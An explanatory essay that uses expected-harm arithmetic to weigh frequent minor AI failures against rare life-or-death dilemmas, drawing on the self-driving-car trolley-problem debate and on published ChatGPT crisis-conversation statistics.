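# Frequent minor failures and rare life-or-death dilemmas: which do more harm when AI systems are widely deployed

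## The argument in numbers

When an AI system deals with the public, a *minor failure* is a discourtesy, small privacy lapse or nuisance that does little harm to the person affected on any one occasion. For example, a chat assistant gives a curt answer, a delivery robot blocks the pavement, or a kitchen speaker repeats something private in front of a visitor. A *life-or-death dilemma* is a far rarer, real situation in which the system's choice affects who dies or is gravely injured, and the system usually has to choose under considerable uncertainty. A robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) faces one when a child runs out from behind a van and there is a cyclist in the next lane.

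Discussions of machine ethics have often focused on an idealised form of such dilemmas, the *trolley case*. This is an imagined choice in which serious harm is unavoidable, and the agent knows the outcomes and decides who is harmed. The name comes from a philosophers' puzzle about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone steers it onto a track where it will kill one. In the self-driving car version, a person appears in front of the car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can only run her over or hit the wall and kill its passenger. It would not be a trolley case if the car could still stop, if it had no control left, or if nobody could tell who would die.

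*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports that MIT's online game, the Moral Machine, gathered 40 million decisions about life-or-death dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. One question was whether a self-driving car should spare law-abiding bystanders or jaywalking pedestrians. Most people chose the bystanders, according to MIT News.

Some writers think designers of everyday AI have more reason to worry about the small failures, because these happen over and over to millions of people. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

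1. People use AI systems so much that minor failures happen in very large numbers.
2. Life-or-death dilemmas happen very seldom.
3. It makes sense to add up harms to different people, small harms included.
4. Minor failures outnumber the deaths by a larger factor than the factor by which a death is worse than a minor failure.
5. So minor failures do more harm in total.
6. So designers should put more effort into preventing them than into dilemmas.

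Few people would dispute that minor failures are common and life-or-death dilemmas are rare, but a death is also vastly worse than five wasted minutes. To compare the total harm from each, we need a way to multiply the number of cases by their severity. Minor failures do more harm overall if the ratio between the frequencies is larger than the ratio between the severities.

The usual way to compare frequent minor failures with rare life-or-death dilemmas is by *expected harm*. For each kind of failure, this is the number of interactions, times the chance of that failure in each interaction, times how bad the failure is. The total expected harm is the sum over all kinds of failure.

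H = N × (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …)

N is the number of interactions in a period such as a year. Each p is the chance that one kind of failure occurs in an interaction, and each s is that failure's *severity weight*, a measure of how bad its harm is on a scale shared with other harms.

Safety engineers have long calculated risk as severity (s) times likelihood (p), and Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, urge people who test AI models to do the same. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 grade how bad a failure is, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. Benchmark results therefore mostly provide a number that resembles p, but no value for s.

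A benchmark measures how often a model fails when someone makes a harmful request, so to estimate p, the probability of failure per query, one must multiply that rate by how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues do this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older chat model. It refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones, which look similar. But hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats, so their implied rate of bad answers is about 7 in 100,000 queries, against 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. Determining which does more harm would also require severity weights.

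### Who has said what

Several people have stated parts of the argument, but nobody seems to have put them together and calculated whether minor failures or deaths in dilemmas do more harm.

The philosopher Himmelreich, in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, argued that small changes to how every car drives add up to a big difference. Shank and Gott (2020), in *Exposed by AIs! People Personally Witness Artificial Intelligence Exposing Personal Information*, drew attention to AI exposing personal information in everyday life, and asked that AI ethics research study ordinary interactions with personal technology as well as dilemmas.

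*LLM Harms*, a review of 200 studies by Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), contains the fullest comparison of severity with frequency. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chat assistant.) They describe a tension between severe but infrequent failures, such as an AI medical adviser giving fatal advice once, and slight but widespread ones, such as students learning less because they hand their homework to ChatGPT. They write that a moderate harm can become more serious at scale, and imagine millions of users getting subtly biased answers every day until the bias becomes established in society. They also think that sensational, rare harms get too much public attention compared with mundane ones.

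This is close to the argument above but stops well short of the conclusion. The harm that grows with scale in their example is moderate, and it is hard to say whether a curt reply would qualify. They suggest mitigation and monitoring for moderate, regular harms, and zero tolerance for grave failures in critical uses, even if that means keeping the system out of those uses until someone has shown it to be safe. They do not suggest worrying less about grave failures. They also state that measuring how often each harm occurs was beyond the scope of their review, so they had no totals to compare.

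*AI Mismatches* (2025), a work on identifying harmful AI projects before anyone builds them, plots the same two quantities, the frequency and severity of errors, but reaches a more lenient conclusion. It suggests that rare but severe errors might be acceptable, as might common but mild ones, and advises against projects whose errors are both common and severe. By this standard, neither a rude assistant nor a one-in-a-billion dilemma would necessarily rule out a product. But it doesn't rank common, mild errors against rare, severe ones, so it doesn't settle which do more harm.

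### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that small things add up may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

The *risk claim* is that small chances of grave harm add up to many deaths. A car that approaches every crosswalk slightly too fast will almost never hit anyone, but a whole fleet that drives this way will kill people over a year. Himmelreich's crosswalk cases are examples of this. Supporting the risk claim requires multiplying accident rates by how much the fleet drives. It doesn't require comparing an annoyance with a death, because the harm on both sides of the comparison is death or injury.

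The far bolder *nuisance claim* is that small, certain harms, such as wasted minutes, together outweigh a few deaths. Accident statistics alone could not establish this. The claim also requires a severity weight for annoyance on the same scale as the weight for a death, and the moral premise that harms to different people may be added in this way. Some philosophers reject that premise when the harm on one side is trivial and the harm on the other is the loss of a life.

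People were converting minutes into lives long before chatbots. MacTrast retells a story in which Steve Jobs pressed the engineers of the first Macintosh to make it start up ten seconds faster. He reasoned that five million users would save 50 million seconds a day, which over a year was probably dozens of lifetimes, so the engineers would have saved a dozen lives. The engineer who told the story found the pitch "pretty humorous" and doubted that it had much effect. Jobs also overestimated the total, since 50 million seconds a day adds up to about 580 years annually, or seven or eight lifetimes of 75 years. His reasoning has the same form as the nuisance claim and the same weakness, because the slow start-up had not put anyone's life in danger.

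The *priority claim* says that design effort should go to the everyday cases. It depends on what engineers can achieve in the next month, so the total harm is only part of the evidence for it. It could be true even if the nuisance claim is false, for example, if nobody knows how to make a machine choose better in a dilemma but a few weeks' work would stop a delivery robot from parking on wheelchair ramps. It could also be false even if the nuisance claim is true, if most minor failures have causes that are too expensive to remove.

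The boundary between everyday cases and dilemmas is blurry. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* gives the example of a self-driving car in the middle lane of a highway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. Wherever the car sits within its lane, it shifts a little risk from some people to others. This situation recurs all day long, with no emergency and no certain victim, but the choice of position affects who may die. Total expected harm is the same whether lane position is classed as an everyday case or a dilemma, because the tiny chance of a death is counted either way. However, the classification could decide whether everyday cases are found to do more harm than dilemmas.

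### A million household robots

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates. One million household robots each have 100 interactions with people every day, which makes 36.5 billion interactions a year. In 1 of every 1,000 interactions, the robot commits a minor failure that wastes five minutes of somebody's time, for example by tidying away the car keys. In 1 of every billion, it faces a life-or-death dilemma. It makes the wrong choice in half of these dilemmas, and each wrong choice leads to one avoidable death, of someone with 40 years left to live.

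| Event | Times a year | Loss each time | Total loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failure, 1 in 1,000 interactions | 36.5 million | 5 minutes | about 347 person-years |
| Minor failure, 1 in 100 interactions | 365 million | 5 minutes | about 3,470 person-years |
| Wrong choice in a dilemma | 18.25 | 40 years | 730 person-years |

At the lower failure rate, wrong choices in dilemmas do about twice as much harm as minor failures, even though the minor failures outnumber them two million to one. If the robots had minor failures ten times as often, those failures would do nearly five times as much harm as the wrong choices. Both rates sound plausible for a household robot, which is a reason not to trust intuition about "millions of times".

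The point at which the order flips follows from the formula. Write p and s with the letter m for minor failures and d for extra deaths in dilemmas. The two totals are equal when

N × p(m) × s(m) = N × p(d) × s(d)

and, after dividing both sides by N and rearranging, when

p(m) / p(d) = s(d) / s(m).

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*, the number of minor failures per extra death at which the two totals are equal. Forty years contain about 21 million minutes, or about 4.2 million five-minute periods, so the ratio here is 4.2 million. At the lower rate the robots commit 2 million minor failures for each extra death, so the deaths do more harm, but at the higher rate they commit 20 million, and the minor failures do more. The totals would be equal at about 1 failure in 480 interactions.

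The table counts a minute of nuisance as equal to a minute of life lost, which overstates the harm of many minor failures. A person who spends five minutes looking for car keys is annoyed, but she is still alive for those five minutes. If a minute of nuisance is instead a tenth as bad as a minute of life lost, the break-even ratio rises to 42 million and the clumsy robots' minor failures come to 347 person-years instead of 3,470, so the dilemmas again do more harm. Other minor failures, such as a humiliating remark or a leaked secret, might need to count for many more minutes than they take up. Anyone defending the nuisance claim therefore has to defend a particular weight, because changing it by a factor of ten is enough to reverse the result.

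The risk claim is much easier to satisfy with the same fleet. If each ordinary interaction, with no dilemma involved, has a 1 in a billion chance of killing somebody, say by a fall over a robot on the stairs, that adds 36.5 deaths a year. This is twice the number from wrong choices in dilemmas, so everyday situations cause more harm than dilemmas even when wasted time isn't counted.

### What scale changes

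N dropped out of the break-even formula because scale multiplies both sides equally, so large scale alone is no argument for either side. A fleet of only 1,000 robots would commit 36,500 minor failures a year and meet a dilemma about once in 27 years. Its owner would hear only about minor failures and might conclude that dilemmas are purely theoretical, although the ratio between the two expected harms is the same as for a million robots.

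With enough use the rare events do turn up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so that even one trolley case per 12 billion miles would give about 1,000 a year. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the corresponding point about chatbots. If a model gets a million queries a day and one in a million leads to a harmful answer, it produces one harmful answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any particular day is lower, about 63 per cent, because some days will have two or three.)

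Scale does matter for other comparisons. It determines the total amount of harm, and so whether a repair with a fixed cost is worth making. It also matters when comparing products. Yu and colleagues tested how chat models answer American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts, and gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave substandard answers 12.5 per cent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for gpt-5.6-sol, largely because the calculation assigns it 59 per cent of use and claude-sonnet-5 3 per cent. Yu and colleagues present the estimate as an illustration of their method, not a count of injured people.

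N cancels only if each failure does the same harm however many others there are. One delivery robot on a pavement is an inconvenience, but thirty may make the street impassable for someone in a wheelchair. The same applies to the subtly biased answers that Chen and colleagues describe, if the damage comes from everybody receiving the same slant. In such cases the harm per small failure, s, grows with N, so greater scale makes small failures matter more relative to the rare dilemmas. Anyone who relies on this effect has to show that it occurs, because there is no reason to expect it for failures such as lost car keys.

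### What a better choice could save

A dilemma usually does harm whichever option is chosen, so a better rule of choice can prevent only the difference in harm between the options. This difference is the *avoidable harm*, the part of the expected harm that a better design would remove. Suppose that in each of the 36.5 dilemmas a year, one person with 40 years left dies whatever the robot does, and that wrong choices cause the further 18.25 deaths. The dilemmas would then cause the loss of 2,190 person-years, more than six times the 347 lost to minor failures at the lower rate. A robot that always chose correctly would save no more than 730 of those 2,190.

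In the tunnel case, the saving is even smaller. One person dies either way, and if the passenger and the pedestrian have the same number of years left, the difference in expected harm is zero. Most people still think it matters which of them the car kills. They care about who had a right to be where and who took on the risk, and a sum of lost years leaves this out. So a low score for trolley cases in this calculation shows that little harm depends on the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice is morally unimportant.

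Preventing the dilemmas altogether would save all 2,190 person-years. A robot that moves more slowly on stairs, or a car that brakes earlier near parked vans, gets into fewer of them. That saving comes from better everyday behaviour, so it supports the priority claim.

Minor failures need the same treatment, because no redesign will remove them all. Suppose one year of engineering could either halve the minor failures at the lower rate or correct one in ten of the wrong choices in dilemmas. Halving the minor failures would save about 174 person-years and correcting the choices would save 73, so the engineers would do more good by working on the minor failures. This holds even though the nuisance claim is false for this fleet, since before any repair the wrong choices alone account for about twice as many lost person-years as the minor failures (730 against 347).

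## The dispute over trolley cases in the ethics of self-driving cars

Philosophers were arguing about dilemmas and everyday situations in the ethics of self-driving cars years before most people had used a chat assistant. By 2017, newspaper columns, policy documents and research papers were treating the trolley case as the central moral problem, and a few critics had begun to object. Their argument was an early version of the claim that small things add up, applied to injuries and deaths.

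### Himmelreich's four worries

Himmelreich's 2018 paper makes a detailed case for turning to everyday driving, but it doesn't ask anyone to give up trolley cases. He thinks that comparing pairs of them helps philosophers find out which differences matter morally, and that they work well in classrooms and psychology experiments. They also bring out an awkward fact about customers, which is that most people would not want to use a car that makes the choices they themselves consider ethically better. (The conflict may be milder in real traffic. When Krügel studied choices that involved risks instead of certain outcomes, participants were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.)

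Himmelreich objects to using trolley cases as a model of the moral problems that self-driving cars raise. One of his worries is that such cases may hardly be possible. A trolley case requires that the car cannot avoid a collision but still has enough control to choose who gets hurt. If the car's systems have failed, a crash may be unavoidable, but the car can't choose who gets hurt. If the car is working and a pedestrian steps out, the outcome depends on speed. At low speed the car has time to choose, but driving into a wall might only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them, so the two harms are not equal. If the car is going fast enough for the wall to kill its passenger, it has probably lost the control it would need to choose. Himmelreich says only that the two conditions "might" conflict, because the answer depends on engineering facts he can't settle.

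Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, makes a stronger claim on similar grounds. She argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know. If she is right, engineers have a simple rule for such emergencies. But the rule answers the moral question only for someone who already agrees that the car should take the least risky course, whoever is in front of it.

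A more familiar complaint is that trolley cases are too rare to matter, but Himmelreich calls this implausible. He argues in a footnote that rare situations are certain to occur in the long run, and that manufacturers have to program a car to do something in an unavoidable collision whether or not one ever happens. Unlike the argument in numbers, his case for focusing on everyday driving doesn't rely on dilemmas being rare. However, his reasons show only that somebody has to think about rare cases. How much thought they deserve still depends partly on how often they happen.

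His remaining worries are about what anyone could do with an answer to a trolley case:

- Trolley cases suit a car that follows a stated principle, such as "save the greater number". Engineers now often train neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, and the reasons for a network's choices are hard to read off from it.
- They ask what one individual should do. A society whose members disagree deeply about such choices needs a compromise they can live with, which is a political problem.
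- An agreed answer to one case may not carry over to the next. It could change with the ages of the people involved or with who caused the danger, and real cars have to act on probabilities. Himmelreich also doubts that people's intuitions are a good guide to situations so unlike any they know.

### The crosswalk

Himmelreich's main example of an everyday situation is a car approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs an exact speed at each distance, and the right speed depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely people are to be walking in that neighbourhood at that hour. Himmelreich calls this the challenge of *specificity*. Engineers can't meet it just by copying human drivers, because drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's age, race and income. Pedestrians may also behave differently around self-driving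 cars, for example by stepping into the road because they expect the car to stop.

Himmelreich calls the other challenge *scale*. How one reasonable driver approaches crosswalks makes no significant difference to the total number of accidents, so it isn't worth agonising over. But a manufacturer's choice is a policy, because it governs every car with that software at every crosswalk. He expects the resulting "statistical injuries and deaths" to be sizeable. They are statistical because one can predict roughly how many people will be hurt, but not who.

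Himmelreich doesn't estimate the number, so he identifies a source of harm without measuring it. His argument also supports only the risk claim, since he never suggests that enough discourtesies would outweigh a death.

The small harms in the example are side effects of making the car safer. A car that brakes early delays its passengers, and Himmelreich lists mobility among the values that designers have to trade against safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet passes crosswalks 10 billion times a year with one passenger in each car. Slowing down more delays each passenger by two seconds and saves ten lives a year in total, each with 40 years left. The delay adds up to about 634 person-years, against 400 person-years of life saved. The cars should not slow down if a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of life lost, but they should if it is a tenth as bad, because the delay then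 counts for only 63 person-years. An engineer who sets the approach speed makes this kind of choice, whether or not she realizes it.

Other choices at the crosswalk are harder to see, such as how hard cars brake and accelerate, which changes the noise and pollution from a whole fleet. US law also gives manufacturers that want to limit their liability a reason to make their cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones, because the damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants lose. This could shift a good deal of risk onto poor pedestrians even if no car ever faced a dilemma.

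### Why certainty matters

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020, first published in 2016), Goodall had already proposed risk management as an alternative to trolley cases. He worried that the trolley problem would marginalise the whole field if the public came to see it as the only ethical question about automated vehicles. He also objected that it offers only two options when a driver usually has more, and assumes the car knows its surroundings and the result of each action. Unlike Himmelreich, he considered the rarity of trolley cases an objection to using them.

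Nyholm and Smids found three differences between the trolley problem and programming self-driving cars for accidents. The people who program a car decide in advance, and many parties have a stake in the decision, whereas the person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot. The trolley problem also leaves out moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash. And programmers have to reason about risk and uncertainty, which Nyholm and Smids consider categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

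The last difference matters most for weighing frequent harms against rare ones. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argued that the principles philosophers have drawn from trolley cases can't be applied to anything else. In particular, we can't use them to decide when someone may do something useful that puts unidentified people at risk, such as driving or putting up a building. Fried holds that such conduct causes virtually all the harm people do to others, apart from crime.

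Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, summarises the features Fried finds in trolley problems: an individual makes a single decision, a short chain of causes leads to the outcome, the individual knows the outcome in advance, and the reasoning can't be scaled up to a larger number and variety of cases. By contrast, a manufacturer choosing how fast its cars approach crosswalks is an organisation setting a policy for a great many journeys. Many other events come between its choice and any injury, it can't know who will be injured, and its reasoning has to hold for crosswalks its engineers have never seen.

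Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that philosophers' attempts to extend such principles fail. Contractualists judge conduct by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and they hope to avoid adding up harms and benefits across people. Fried concludes that many of their principles are aggregation by another name, and that the rest work only for "a handful of oddball cases". These remaining principles would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky activities.

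The principle that nobody may kill one person to spare many others an inconvenience sounds right when the death is certain. But almost every car journey carries a tiny chance of killing somebody, and people make many journeys for convenience. If the principle forbids imposing even tiny chances of death, it forbids driving. If it allows them when enough people benefit, it seems to permit adding up benefits to different people after all.

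In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez (2020) approach the question from the perspective of safety engineering. They call arguments from driverless dilemmas "too contrived to be of practical use" and say that neither engineers nor policymakers should rely on them. In their view, any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and thinking about trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to make cars better at it.

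### Keeling's reply

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies to most of these objections. He begins with what he calls the "Not Going to Happen" argument, which has two premises:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which somebody must be harmed and the car has to choose how to distribute the harm.
2. Self-driving cars will not meet such dilemmas.

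The conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to which values should guide a car's decisions. Keeling thinks the second premise is probably false. For example, a bus might swerve into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, leaving the car to either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. But his main point is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. It also depends on the assumption that a case is relevant to design only if cars will actually meet it, which he rejects.

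Keeling compares idealised moral cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts quite well how many real gases respond to heating or compression. Keeling suggests that an idealised moral case can similarly isolate one feature of an action and show whether it makes a moral difference.

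In one well-known case, a trolley driver whose brakes have failed can steer away from five workmen and kill one instead. In another, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people think the driver may steer but the surgeon may not operate, even though the numbers are the same. So something besides the amount of harm seems to matter. Keeling adds a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd, or brake and let the skid continue. Keeling thinks the car may brake. If so, its designers can't treat harm the car causes as equivalent to harm it fails to prevent.

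Keeling uses these cases against De Freitas and colleagues, whom he reads as holding that harm is the only thing that matters. That reading is stronger than the words he quotes, since someone can make avoiding harm the main safety goal and still accept other moral limits. He agrees with them that trolley cases will not help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm, but he says that complaining about this is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

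The comparison with gases has a weakness. Physicists can measure a real gas to find out where the ideal gas law stops working, such as at very high pressure. But people can use only further intuitions to check whether a principle drawn from two clear-cut options still holds when a car faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone, and they may not have clear intuitions about such small chances.

Keeling's answer to the objection about risk is that uncertainty changes how a car should combine values, but not what the values are. He uses the standard model of decision-making under risk. The car considers several ways the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out and one in which she doesn't. For each action, it multiplies its degree of belief in each possibility by the moral value of the outcome, and adds the results:

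EU(a) = cr(w₁) × u(x₁) + cr(w₂) × u(x₂) + …

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, cr(w) is the car's degree of belief in one possibility, and u(x) is the value of what would happen in it. The car should take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a pedestrian will step out, and that hard braking would certainly save her but would jolt the passengers. The car should brake if hitting her is more than 1,000 times as bad as the jolt. Its sensors can help estimate the chance that she steps out, but not how bad a death is compared with a jolt. Keeling says there is no point in talking about expected utility before settling what utility is.

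This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that risk makes trolley cases irrelevant. In an expected-harm calculation, trolley cases can inform the severity weights, s, though they don't help estimate the probabilities, p. For instance, they could show that a death the car causes should count for more than a death it allows.

But the reply works only if every wrong has a finite weight. Suppose a designer decides from a trolley case that killing an innocent person is infinitely bad. Then any chance of killing one, however small, outweighs every benefit of a journey, and the car should never drive, which is the paralysis Fried describes. With a finite weight the car can drive, but a large enough number of smaller benefits can then justify a risk of death. Keeling's model leaves room for a moral difference between killing and letting die, but it doesn't avoid aggregation.

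It also doesn't follow that trolley cases deserve most of the design effort, and Keeling doesn't say they do. His question about a car's values covers everyday traffic as well as dilemmas, and he says in a footnote that other issues, such as the risks of the transition to automated vehicles, need "at least as much attention". He accepts that one objection to some uses of trolley cases is decisive. Some philosophers have designed rules that would take a crash as input and return the permissible actions. One such rule permits whichever action gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. The objection is that a real car may lack data on how many people are involved, let alone their chances, and usually doesn't work by explicit rules. Keeling would rather philosophers explain what matters morally, so that engineers can consider it when making technical decisions.

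The standard trolley cases also don't show how to weigh minor failures against deaths, which the nuisance claim requires, because they usually set deaths against other deaths. A person could have firm views about the trolley driver and the surgeon without any idea how many blocked pavements would be as bad as one death. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?* (2021) suggests that designers might instead first get the balance of risks right in everyday driving decisions, and then reason from there to the extreme cases.

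### When practising for dilemmas costs lives

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends explain why good answers to trolley cases could still be bad instructions for a car. They start with how engineers build the software. In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from training examples, so engineers influence its behaviour by choosing the examples. Among other things, engineers have to decide how many examples should show accidents the car can't avoid.

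Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how to train a self-driving car. One wants to train it mainly for the situations it is most likely to meet. The other replies that unavoidable accidents may be rare, but it is extremely important that the car does the right thing in them. The first answers that too much training on accidents could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even cause more accidents.

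Suppose both programmers want to save as many lives as possible. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that a fleet kills 1,000 people a year in ordinary crashes and another 20 through bad choices in dilemmas. Extra training on dilemmas prevents all 20 deaths but makes ordinary driving 3 per cent more dangerous, which kills 30 more people. The programmers should leave the dilemmas out of the training, even though the car will sometimes swerve into five people to avoid one. This choice still follows the principle of saving the most lives, because they are applying it to everything the car does.

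This is a strong reason not to treat each dilemma as a separate design problem. Basl and Behrends don't claim to have measured how often the trade-off occurs, and practice at emergencies might make a car better at ordinary driving, for example by teaching it to notice danger sooner. They also don't recommend any particular mix of training examples.

A car with no training for dilemmas will still do something when it meets one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) accepts that a car must be able to respond to these situations, and adds that their rarity is a technical problem because a learning system needs many examples. But LaCroix objects to using dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. A month after the Moral Machine results came out, three of the researchers involved published a proposal for automating ethical decisions by combining people's votes. A car that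 scored well on such data would show that it agrees with the average respondent. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat this agreement as a measure of ethics, since philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear right answer and use them to explore why people's intuitions differ.

He also describes a death that did not involve a choice between victims. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. The software apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or some other object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. Better recognition of people with bicycles might have saved her, but even a perfect answer to the trolley problem would not have.

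### How often trolley cases happen

People in the industry often say that trolley cases don't happen. Freewheeling quotes the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, who said the company's cars had never had to pick between a baby stroller and a grandmother, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said such questions never come up for human drivers either.

The figure of 1,000 trolley cases a year is a reply to this view, but only one of the two numbers behind it is based on an estimate. Freewheeling credits the worldwide total of 12 trillion miles to Samuel Schwartz, who was reporting other people's estimates. The rate of one case per 12 billion miles isn't based on data. Freewheeling introduces it with the word "say", and it divides evenly into the total. So the calculation isn't evidence that about 1,000 cases occur each year.

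Chatham's experience doesn't refute the guess either. At one case per 12 billion miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would meet one about every 120 years on average. Rejecting that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 36 billion miles without a case.

The frequency also depends on what counts as a trolley case. Freewheeling's loose definition includes any choice between actions that all foreseeably lead to harm. Its example is a driver on an icy road who runs over a rabbit because braking might cause a fatal skid. Many drivers will have faced a choice like that. Himmelreich's stricter definition requires that a collision be certain and the outcomes known, and hardly any cases may meet it. People can therefore give very different rates even when they agree about what happens on the road.

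A made-up rate can show how much could depend on these choices. If self-driving cars did all of the world's driving, met 1,000 trolley cases a year and chose wrongly in half of them, and each wrong choice caused one extra death, there would be 500 avoidable deaths a year, or one per 24 billion miles. Any improvement in everyday driving that prevented more than 500 deaths a year would then save more lives than perfect choices in every trolley case.

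The same test applies to the nuisance claim, though the result is less certain. If each victim had 40 years left, the 500 deaths would mean a loss of 20,000 person-years. Spread over 12 trillion miles, that is about a twentieth of a second per mile. If a minute of delay were as bad as a minute of life lost, software that wasted a twentieth of a second on every mile would do as much harm as all the wrong choices. If delay is a tenth as bad, the software would have to waste half a second per mile. If trolley cases are a hundred times more common than the guess in Freewheeling, the two figures rise to about five seconds and fifty seconds per mile.

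## Usage records of chat assistants

Companies that run chat assistants can count how often serious situations arise because every conversation passes through their computers, while people who argue about trolley cases on the road have to guess how often those occur. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published estimates of how often their users seem to be in serious trouble.

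### People in crisis

The figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides to what a mental health crisis looks like in a chat and how the model should respond, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It then estimated what share of weekly users and of messages showed signs of a crisis. It doesn't say how many conversations it examined.

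OpenAI gave only percentages, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Multiplying each percentage by that total gives the number of people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
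| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

A share of 0.15 per cent is about 1 user in 670, which comes to 1.2 million people a week, or about two every second. OpenAI can fairly call such conversations "extremely rare" and also say, as MyJoyOnline reports it told the BBC, that the small percentage is a meaningful number of people.

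For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The table's rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the two groups are the same people, to 2.4 million, if nobody is in both.

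False alarms are a bigger problem. OpenAI says that because real cases are rare, it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users in every million are really planning suicide, and that the company's system detects 900 of them but also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users, or about 600 people. It would then report 1,500 users per million, or 0.15 per cent, when the true share is 0.1 per cent. Two in five of the people flagged would not be in danger, and the true weekly total would be 800,000 instead of 1.2 million. OpenAI doesn't say how many of its cases are false alarms, and it warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

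The number of users had since grown to more than 900 million a week in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the October 2025 rate to 900 million users and estimates more than 1.35 million people a week. This assumes that the rate has held. It may have fallen if newer users mostly want help with homework, or risen if people have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

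### Rare per message, common per week

The second step of the numerical argument, that life-or-death dilemmas are very rare, does not hold for chat assistants. About 1 in 2,000 ChatGPT messages contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500,000 times the rate of one dilemma per billion interactions assumed for the hypothetical household robots.

Conversations about suicide can be life-or-death dilemmas, since a person may live or die depending on whether the assistant keeps talking, offers a crisis line or refuses to answer. They differ from trolley cases because nobody else has to suffer for the person to get help. The reply might matter a great deal to each of the 1.2 million people OpenAI counted, but many of them will never attempt suicide, so the number whose lives depend on it is smaller.

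The risk of false alarms also affects how an assistant should reply. Urging a crisis line on a novelist who is asking about a character's death is a minor failure, but mistaking a person in danger for a novelist could be fatal. Suppose the system in the example above has a more sensitive setting, which detects 950 of the 1,000 people in danger but wrongly flags 2,000 others instead of 600. It detects 50 more people and raises 1,400 more false alarms, or 28 for each additional person detected. The sensitive setting is better if missing a person in danger is more than 28 times as bad as giving somebody an unwanted phone number, and hardly anyone would doubt that it is. Designers who choose such a setting accept tens of minor failures, rather than millions, to avoid each grave one.

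### How often the replies fall short

Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in crisis, and OpenAI gives no such rate for real conversations. It reports only that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent compared with the August 2025 version. The rate could have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 0.1 per cent to 0.035 per cent. If we count one reply for each of the 1.2 million people, 42,000 people a week would still get a poor reply in the first case and 420 in the second.

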